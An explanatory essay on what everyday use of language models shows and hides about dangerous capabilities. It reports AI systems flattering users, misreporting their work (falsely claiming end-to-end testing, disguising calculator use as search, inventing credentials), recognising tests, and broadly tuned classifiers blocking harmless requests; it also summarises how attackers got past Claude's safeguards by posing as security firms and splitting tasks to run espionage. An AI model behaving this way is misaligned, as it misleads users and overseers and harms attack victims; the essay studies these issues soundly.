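# What everyday use of a language model reveals and hides about its dangerous capabilities

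## What is a dangerous capability, and how does a model differ from the product people use?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a great deal of text and can then answer questions, write prose and write code. Most people use one through a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. For example, a user might paste a broken script into the chat window and get back a corrected version. A tester at an AI company or a government institute may connect the same model to a practice network of computers, give it a command line and several hours, and instruct it to break in. The tester sees much more of what the model can do than the user does.

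Everyday use means using a model through its ordinary product for one's own tasks, without trying to find its limits. Many people judge how dangerous AI is by everyday use, while developers and governments rely more on deliberate testing. To compare the two kinds of evidence, readers need a few terms and some knowledge of what lies between a trained model and its user.

### Capability, propensity, uplift and risk

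A capability is something a model can do under at least one feasible setup of prompts, tools, running time and further training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that over 100 experts helped write, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". People tend to leave out the conditions. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinical study that tests a small, older model with its reasoning mode off, no tools and no web search, and then announces that language models fail at diagnosis. The paper argues that a capability claim that omits the setup is really a claim about one testing configuration.

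A model's success rate at a task depends on the setup. Everyday use gives a rough estimate of that rate for one or two setups, usually cheap ones. Whether the model has the capability depends on its highest success rate across every setup that somebody could feasibly build. A single genuine success can therefore show that the model has the capability, but however many times it fails in weak setups, it might still succeed in a stronger one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses "competence" for having a capability and "performance" for successfully showing it.

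The definition doesn't specify how high p has to be or what counts as "feasible". A success rate of one in two hundred is enough for an attacker who can retry at almost no cost and see immediately whether an attempt worked, but it is nearly useless to someone who ruins an expensive batch of material with each failure. Feasibility also differs between a teenager with a laptop and a state laboratory.

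Propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes this distinction in nearly the same words. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other means available, such as a search engine, a textbook or a knowledgeable friend. Because uplift is a comparison, nobody can measure it by examining the model alone. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. They use "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

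None of these implies the next. Suppose a model is capable of finding a certain kind of memory error in a program when it has the full source code and a debugger. It may still not tend to look for such errors. Given a broken script, it will normally fix the script, and if asked outright to get into someone's server, it may decline. Even if it readily helps anyone who asks, a professional attacker who already has a scanner that finds the same errors gets no uplift from it, though a beginner may get a lot. The beginner's gain may still add little risk if the only program with the flaw runs on a few machines with no internet connection, or if its maintainers used the same model last month and have already repaired the flaw.

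### When an impressive skill counts as dangerous

A dangerous capability is one that makes serious harm materially easier, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a pathogen. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, gives a usable account of "materially" in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. An impressive skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A constraint is whatever currently stops a person, whether a lack of knowledge, money, materials, staff, access or time. Musheno calls the capability significantly dangerous when it lets more people cause the harm, or when it substantially improves the speed, scale, reliability or concealment with which they can do so.

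Musheno describes this using ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome, such as the compromise of a critical computer system or the release of a lethal pathogen, becomes feasible for a particular actor. The gate's height represents how hard it is for that actor to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there. Hardly anyone starts at the bottom, since a criminal group may already have money and infrastructure, and a university laboratory has equipment and trained staff. The model adds some of the missing rungs.

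Whether a skill is dangerous depends on who uses it and what outcome is in question. An explanation of uranium enrichment gives a private person some of the knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon, but that person still lacks centrifuges and fissile material and cannot build one. A state with a civilian nuclear industry and its own physicists already has most of what it needs, and the same explanation could supply something it is missing. In some cases the actor is the model itself, working as an agent towards something its operators did not intend, and its means are the tools and access they gave it.

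Ordinary benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test tasks, mostly tell a reader whether a model can complete the task. CSIS lists six further things that a test for danger should measure:

1. the harmful outcome, and the threshold at which it counts as reached;
2. the actor, and the part of the ladder that actor already has;
3. the obstacle that the model takes out of the actor's way, or makes smaller;
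4. how much faster, larger, more dependable or harder to detect the harmful act becomes, and how much less skill it takes;
5. what people must still do themselves, and which physical barriers are left;
6. whether the same skill also strengthens the defence.

The account makes it easy to spot both vague alarm and vague reassurance, but it doesn't specify how much weakening is enough. Two careful people could agree on every fact about a model and an actor and still disagree about whether to call the capability dangerous, because one thinks saving an expert two weeks is material and the other doesn't.

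Safeguards are measures that limit what users can obtain from a model. They can greatly reduce the risk without changing the model's capabilities, so it helps to distinguish the model from the product.

### The layers between the trained model and the user

Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model, such as GPT-5, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models of different sizes and capabilities with a chat interface, web access and other software. Users interact with the system, and several layers shape the output they see.

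Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but tends simply to continue whatever text it receives. Chat training, the first layer added to this model, teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward the answers that people prefer, and in subjects like mathematics and code reward answers that a computer confirms are correct. Chat training mostly makes the model's skills easier to use. A skill that the base model displayed only when the surrounding text happened to call for it now appears in response to a plain request. The model also loses some variety, because it settles into one manner of answering and tends to keep to it unless the prompt leads it to answer differently.

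Refusals come from the same kind of training. A refusal shows a model's propensity, but it is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge or ability to do the task. Testers avoid this ambiguity by using a helpful-only model, a version that its developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse.

A classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the model, that checks requests or answers and blocks those it identifies as harmful. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described how it uses classifiers in its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but has more safeguards. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, or about biology and chemistry, an older model called Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The classifiers have to cover close to a whole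 subject because much of the work is dual use. For example, a hospital's security engineer and a person planning to hack the hospital may type the same question. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and accepted that they would catch harmless requests too. According to the model's technical documentation, a Fable 5 user in effect gets Opus 4.8's answers on hacking tasks.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It adds nothing to what the model can do.

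Product settings are less visible. The company usually gives the model a system prompt, which is a set of instructions and background information placed before the user's first message. These instructions can limit the model to customer service or call for short answers. Another setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists five levels of reasoning effort for Fable 5, from "low" to "max". At low effort, the model skips some of the intermediate steps that hard problems need. Users who don't change the setting get the level the company chose.

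Which model is used also matters, and users often don't choose it. Companies sell smaller, cheaper versions of their best models, and a product may pass a request to one of them. Gringras and Salahshoor use the term "tier lag" for research that tests the smaller version when the larger one was already on sale, as with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Similarly, people may report that "ChatGPT can't do this" without saying which model failed.

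The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, so it limits how long the model can work. A token is a word or a piece of one. At release, Fable 5 could read up to a million tokens and write up to 128,000 in one response. At Anthropic's launch price of $50 per million tokens written, a full-length response cost $6.40. An agent that wrote 20 million tokens over many responses would have cost $1,000, not counting the text it read. Companies that charge a flat monthly fee therefore have a reason to cap the token budget, and the cap rules out anything the model could do only by working longer.

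Tools are the layer that most clearly adds to what a model can do. Without them, a language model turns text and images into more text. With a command line, it can run a program, read the error message and try something else. With internet access, it can look things up or contact other machines. Chat products include some tools, commonly web search, and leave out others.

With so many layers, "the model" is ambiguous. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses "model", when assessing serious risks, to cover the most advanced versions, variants of these with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use. An everyday user normally encounters only a version in wide use.

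### Five setups, from weakest to strongest

Elicitation is deliberately bringing out the most a model can do at a task. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calls it part science and part craft in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The paper lists techniques that range from better prompts to having several copies of a model criticise one another's work. Under-elicitation is testing so weakly that the result falls well short of what the model can do. Five setups range from a casual question to a serious attempt.

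1. Single chat. A person makes one request, or has a short conversation, in the ordinary product with its default settings. Almost anyone with an internet connection has access to this, and the owner of the broken script needed nothing more.
2. Careful prompting. The person stays in the same product and works on the request: splits the task into parts, supplies examples and background, asks for a plan before an answer, turns up the reasoning effort. Access is equally open. The cost is time, plus enough knowledge of the subject to tell a good answer from a plausible one.
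3. Scaffold with tools. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps, so that it can work as an agent. Programmers can get one ready-made in products such as Claude Code. Others build their own through an API, the interface by which one program calls another.
4. Long or repeated runs. The scaffold stays and the token budget grows. The model may work for hours or days, or make many attempts at one task so that the tester can keep the best, or run as several copies in parallel. Money is the main barrier, so this setup belongs mostly to AI companies, government testers, well-funded research groups and, potentially, organised attackers.
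5. Fine-tuning. Someone trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples or rewards chosen for the task. The developer can always do this. Outsiders can do it with an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone may download, if they have the hardware and the skill. For closed models they depend on a fine-tuning service, where the developer offers one. A thief who stole the parameters would depend on nobody.

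The setups are in order of how much effort and control they involve, and each usually builds on those before it. A later setup doesn't always give a better result, since a badly built scaffold can do worse than a good prompt. The setups also don't correspond neatly to kinds of people. A programmer who works all day with a coding agent is using the third setup, but this is still everyday use because the aim is to get the job done, not to find the model's limits. The AI Security Institute points out that people who mean harm differ in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing power. A setup that is routine for one group may be out of reach for another, so which capabilities count as feasible depends on who is using the model.

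Safeguards vary independently of all five. A company can pay for very long runs with every classifier on, and a researcher Anthropic admits to a trusted-access programme can hold a single chat with some of them off. Testers often have both a stronger setup and fewer safeguards. When a tester reports something users have never seen, either could be the reason. Which one it is affects the conclusion, because anyone with the money may be able to buy a stronger setup, but usually not a version without safeguards.

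## What do people see when they use a language model every day?

More than a billion people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses. Outside work, people mostly ask it questions, but at work they are more than twice as likely to have it produce something, such as edited text or code.

In June 2025 those three uses made up 77% of ChatGPT messages and computer programming only 4.2%, according to the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. By July, about 73% of messages were probably unrelated to work, *What ChatGPT Users Want* reported. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* found that the balance between work and other use followed its earlier trend in the first months of 2026. Making and analysing images and other media grew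 fastest, reaching 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April.

OpenAI takes these figures from individuals' accounts. It warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that they probably understate technical use because they leave out company accounts and Codex, its coding agent. When programmers move work from the chat window to Codex, the figures no longer include that work.

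People use Claude in much the same way, but more often for work. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations came first at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work together made up about a sixth. Personal conversations rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under half at weekends. Requests for recipes peaked at six in the evening, and requests for sleep advice peaked at about five in the morning.

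By mid-2026, only about one in eighteen of OpenAI's weekly users paid for a subscription (more than 50 million of more than 900 million), according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. Only a small fraction of those subscribers run coding agents. Nearly half of American adults use chatbots, most commonly for basic information searches.

OpenAI found in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. But someone can ask for recipes, travel plans and cover letters without ever giving the model anything hard.

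Using an agent looks different from chatting, even when the task is the same. In a typical chat that produces a blog post, the user and Claude go back and forth 13 times, while a typical session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contains a single human prompt. Claude Code also runs more often on Opus, the larger and more capable line of Claude models. In Anthropic's data, Opus handled 54% of Claude Code sessions, compared with 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork, an agent for office work.

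### How far apart users of the same product are

OpenAI uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI tools can do and how most people use them. In *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026), it tried to measure this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so OpenAI treated the count as a sign of how deeply people use them.

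OpenAI compared only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month plan, because they all have the same access to reasoning models and tools. The user at the 95th percentile, whom OpenAI calls a power user, used about seven times as much reasoning as the median user. Power users used almost three times as much per message, so they seem both to write more messages and to ask for more demanding work in each one. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the typical Plus user, not counting Codex, where much of the company's technical work happens.

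This measures how much reasoning people use, and OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't capture the most the tools can do. A mathematician and a person planning a holiday may both be getting everything they need. The comparison also leaves out free users, who are the great majority, and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan, so OpenAI thinks the true overhang is larger.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in wider use. George Osborne (2026) presented the sevenfold figure in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, which announced an expansion of OpenAI for Countries, the programme he runs to bring the company's products to governments. The German technology site heise online, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, described the warning as advertising as well as analysis, since OpenAI would benefit most from more use. It objected that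 these counts don't show that heavier use makes a country more productive. OpenAI had also pointed out that 19% of active users on its business plan had never tried data analysis, and heise replied that those people may have no data to analyse.

The criticism seriously weakens the economic argument but has much less effect on the narrower finding that people paying the same price for the same plan see very different amounts of the model's work.

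The gap in language model use between companies has grown quickly. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers by output tokens per active user and compares the top 10% with the middle 10%. The top group produced 2.6 times as much per active user in January 2026 and 8.3 times as much in June. Because OpenAI ranks firms by the same quantity it compares, some gap was inevitable, so the increase is more informative than the gap itself. Agents probably explain much of the increase. Codex produced 64% of all the text that ChatGPT and Codex generated for business customers in June, and an agent working through a long task writes far more than a chatbot answering a question.

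Token counts don't measure how difficult or how good the work was. An agent that spends an hour making no progress produces more tokens than one that finds the fault at once, and OpenAI concedes that a short answer can be worth more than a long one. An employee at one of the heavy-use firms has probably watched the model do longer and more varied work than an employee at a typical firm has, but has not seen eight times the capability.

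### Karpathy's explanation of the disagreement

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, argued on X that people disagree so sharply about what AI can do because they are using different products, at different times, for different kinds of tasks.

He thought many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT in the previous year and based their opinion on it. The mistakes they laughed at were real, but came from models that were older or weaker than the paid agents of 2026. Even someone who spent $200 a month on the best models would miss most of the recent progress if they used them only for searches, advice and writing, because the progress had been greatest in technical work.

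Karpathy gave two reasons for this. The first is how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but it has no comparable check for whether an essay is good. The second reason is that business customers pay well for technical work, so the companies put more of their staff on it.

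On this account, people who pay for the best agents and use them professionally for programming, mathematics or research have watched a model finish work that they would have expected to take days or weeks. Other users haven't, and both groups describe their own experience accurately. As Karpathy put it, ChatGPT's voice mode can fumble a very simple question while OpenAI's best Codex model spends an hour reorganising a whole body of code, or finds and exploits vulnerabilities in computer systems.

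Karpathy was not a typical observer, since he spent 16 hours a day giving instructions to groups of agents, according to Axios' *The three realities of AI*. But the usage data fit his account fairly well. Anthropic's figures on the split between Opus and smaller models show that people use models of different strengths, and nearly three quarters of messages to agents in OpenAI's business data concern coding or operating computer systems and agents. Anthropic also surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 of them to their usage. Their views of what AI can do now varied with their experience, their country and how exposed their job was to AI, but they largely agreed about how fast it would improve. Computer and mathematical workers made up roughly 30% of that sample, compared with 4% of American employment, so the survey is weak evidence about people who rarely use AI.

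The divide between technical and other work may be narrowing. Between February and June 2026, the number of people using Codex each week at OpenAI's business customers grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. The numbers outside engineering presumably started small, but more people who don't program are now finding out what an agent does.

Karpathy's argument explains why two honest people can disagree, but it doesn't follow that the heavy user is right about danger. Experienced users make mistakes of their own.

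### When a product gives less than the user believes

In April, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model from the era of GPT-4o. Its users expected better, because people tend to assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, the model answered April 2024. A model's statements about itself aren't always reliable, but this answer fits the poor performance that Karpathy described. Someone who judged OpenAI's technology by voice mode that spring was judging a model about two years behind.

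Access also changes from week to week. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it planned to include the model in subscriptions until 22 June, then charge extra for it until the company had more computing capacity. American export controls then took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks. A subscriber who tried Claude in late June could easily have based their opinion of the new model on an older one.

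The safeguards also changed. The day after Fable 5 was released, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% but still barred areas such as virology and toxicology. Many biology students who used Fable 5 in both June and September would therefore have noticed a large improvement from the change in classifiers, even if the model itself had stayed the same.

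In those cases the user saw a notice, but for a short time in June, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that gave none. It applied to requests about developing advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. According to Anthropic's original description, which Willison (2026) copied on 10 June before the company replaced it, "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* contradicts this, describing Fable 5 as quietly passing such requests to a lesser model.

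Fable 5 itself answered, but less well. Anthropic listed three kinds of method for making it less effective. The company could alter the prompt before the model read it, use steering vectors to shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it worked, or adjust its behaviour with a small amount of extra training, without retraining the whole model. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 calls the safeguard "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures.

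Anthropic's launch announcement listed only the visible safeguards, but the company described the hidden one on page 13 of the 319-page system card, and researchers found it within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and that some AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected.

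Late on 10 June Anthropic backed down. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it promised that from that week flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and that API developers would get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms. It called choosing the hidden kind "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. On 11 June it updated the system card to reflect the change.

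Anthropic had estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so hardly any ordinary users would have encountered it. But in the first days, a researcher testing how well Fable 5 could help build AI would have recorded a weak result, with nothing on the screen to suggest that the model could do better.

### What each group of users is in a position to know

Free chat users know how the version they use handles short, everyday requests. Together, these hundreds of millions of people see an enormous range of ordinary mistakes and successes. When the model fails, they can't tell whether the company's best model would have failed too, and they rarely see what a model does when it has a command line and several hours to work.

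Paying users can find out more about what a model can do, but many don't. Among active users on OpenAI's business plan, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Claude users turned on extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason for longer, in only about a third of work conversations. Subscribers who compare models and settings on a problem from their own field learn a good deal about what the models can do in that field, but those who use the paid plan exactly like the free one mainly learn whether the answers have improved.

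People who run agents see a model plan, use tools and recover from errors, which is much closer to what a tester sees. But they see less of the work than they might think. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Most people in that position check the result and some of the steps. The safeguards also still apply to anyone outside a trusted-access programme, so an engineer may know very well how Fable 5 writes software but have no direct experience of how it attacks software.

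AI lab staff use models before anyone else does, and they use them heavily. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked. When Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, it relied partly on extensive use inside the company. It published examples of failures, including one where the model reported testing its work from end to end when it hadn't, but outsiders could do little to check the judgement against their own use. Staff also learn most about the tasks they do themselves, so engineers' daily work doesn't show them whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. To find out, Anthropic had biologists and chemists test a helpful-only version.

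## What does everyday use reveal that testing misses?

Testers have to decide in advance what to look for, so users can run into problems that testing missed. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data without making clear whether they meant a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, with no backup, and the user came back to report that all their data had gone. Sheahan notes that the mistake would have been hard to detect without this complaint.

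Users also stay with a task for longer than most tests last. In another of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT said it would do some work in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited several hours before it said that it couldn't do the work at all. A test that ends after one reply can't catch this. Users also know things that no answer key contains. When someone who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was, ChatGPT described a different earthquake, then insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area.

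*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives three reasons why ordinary tests miss a good deal. Test suites cover too few of the things people do, testers often choose prompts because they are likely to cause trouble, and models can often tell that they are being tested. To measure the third, the researchers showed GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It recognised at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. It usually recognised tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a good result is weaker evidence about how the model will behave with users.

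### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then one of its main models. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well in the company's automated tests, including those of behaviour. The small number of users who got it in an A/B test, which compared their ratings and habits with everyone else's, also seemed to like it. Experienced staff had spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured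 sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had good numbers but a few uneasy experts, and it released the update on the basis of the numbers. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In an early explanation, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

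Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. That seems right, but the episode doesn't simply show that experience beats measurement, because the A/B ratings came from real use too. They recorded whether users liked the responses, while the experts doing the vibe checks focused on how the model behaved. OpenAI also doesn't report how often its experts have felt uneasy about a model that turned out fine, so we can't judge from this case how much weight a hunch deserves.

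Afterwards OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

The episode concerned GPT-4o's propensity to flatter. The earlier version could presumably have written flattery on request, but the update made it flatter people who hadn't asked. Everyday use readily reveals such a change because a great many people encounter it in ordinary conversations. A capability for breaking into computer networks can stay hidden until somebody gives the model the tools and asks it to break in.

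### How developers learn from records of use

Unlike a user, who sees only their own conversations, a developer can search millions. Sheahan used AI models, which she calls judges, to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and assess whether ChatGPT had caused the change. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, in these conversations as in others. The judges also found failures that users seemed not to have noticed. But a search that starts from worsening moods could easily miss failures that please users, such as sycophancy.

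Williams and colleagues use real conversations with earlier models to predict how a new model will behave. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour. The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, this method had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. It was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous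 model.

The method would have caught one new failure before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, which the researchers call "calculator hacking". Their later forecast of this behaviour in GPT-5.4 was far too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. Even that was only about one in 2,800 replies, and a user who got a plausible answer would have had little reason to suspect anything.

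Records of use are much weaker evidence about very rare events. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%. For dangerous capabilities, the more serious gap may be that old conversations contain few requests that depend on something only the new model can do, since people had no reason to make them.

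Outsiders can rarely do this kind of work because the conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges that often only the companies that build advanced models have the most informative evidence about how they behave. The researchers tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to release. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough to give outside auditors a rough idea of which failures are common.

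### The espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Records of use can also reveal what people with harmful aims get a model to do. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that was using Claude Code. The operators had claimed to work for legitimate security firms, and the separate tasks they gave Claude looked routine, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic spent the next ten days banning accounts, warning affected organisations and working out the extent of the operation.

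Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

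The operators built a scaffold that divided each attack among several copies of Claude. Once a person had entered a target, Claude mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it. Inside a network, it collected passwords and other credentials, tried them on further systems, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Most of the tools were standard open-source software. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

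Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work of running the attacks, but people did a good deal of work beforehand. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the scaffold, which people did. The article, *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, also reports his estimate that the operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

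Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security experts doubted how much the report had established. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have hit them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately. Beaumont also said that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, objected that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really accelerated or how often people had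 to step in. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why a Chinese state group would use an American company's closely watched model when it could build its own, and suggested that the group may have wanted to be noticed.

In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) drew partly on his own experience of asking Claude Code for a program he could use for hacking, which it bluntly refused to provide. He also found it suspicious that the attackers apparently got more reliable work out of Claude Code than people usually do.

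Easterly's objection is the most damaging because it concerns uplift. The 80 to 90% figure doesn't show what the group could have done with ordinary automated tools. Murray's point about reliability is weaker. An agent that fails often can still be useful to attackers who have 30 targets and people checking its results, and the campaign did fail against most of its targets. The refusal showed how Claude responds to someone who openly asks for help with hacking, which the group had avoided doing.

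Many of the separate skills would not have surprised a programmer who used Claude Code in 2025. Murray observed that much of the work in a break-in resembles programming. But programmers hadn't seen anyone combine those skills against live targets.

By 2026 this way of working had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found it in every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. Anyone can now download software that provides much of the scaffold GTG-1002 had to build, so the part Klein called hardest has become easier. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step. Google Threat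 Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar shift from simple prompting to autonomous groups of agents.

Reports like these can show what people try to do with a model and how much it helps them, which testing can't. Anthropic says that a biology evaluation can give evidence of a capability but can't show that anyone would use it to develop a weapon. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher meant any harm. Its classifiers had restricted this work to its weakest models, and it judged that the help those models gave was mostly clerical. A test of Anthropic's best model would not have revealed the researcher's interest or how little help they got.

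### Why experience can reveal a capability but can't rule one out

One genuine success is enough to show a capability, so ordinary users can discover abilities that no tester thought to look for, such as a model's skill at working out where a photograph was taken. But they have to check that the model did what it reported. If GTG-1002's operators had trusted Claude's reports, they would have counted stolen passwords that did not work as successes.

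When everyday users fail to get a model to do something dangerous, that doesn't rule out the capability, because a stronger setup might still succeed. And if a billion people never ask a model to attack a network, their use provides almost no evidence about whether it could.

The experiences that become widely known are also unrepresentative. GPT-4o's flattery was easy to recognise from one screenshot. Nobody would have shared a screenshot of calculator hacking, because on screen it looked like an ordinary answer. Dull successes and slightly wrong replies rarely spread widely either, however common they are.

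Threat reports have a similar bias, and Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year for malicious hacking activity. About two thirds had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move from one system to another inside a network, as GTG-1002 did. This sample is also selective, because it includes only accounts whose activity the researchers knew in enough detail. The share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

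Retelling can exaggerate an incident further. In the opening of its article, CyberScoop wrote that the Chinese group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions.

Honest users almost never see harmful use, however much time they spend with a model, because it is a small part of what people do with these products and those responsible try to hide it. For a month, the French-speaking activist used stolen API keys, the codes that give paying customers access to Claude. He mixed his requests in with those of the keys' owners, who could have been paying for part of his campaign without seeing any of it.

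Safeguards remove more of the evidence. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models in the period its 2026 report covers, but their safeguards greatly limited harmful hacking, so this is weak evidence of what the models could do without them. Anthropic's records are also incomplete. The developers of one platform for life scientists built it to use a competitor's model for biology requests that Claude would refuse, and Anthropic can't search that model's records.

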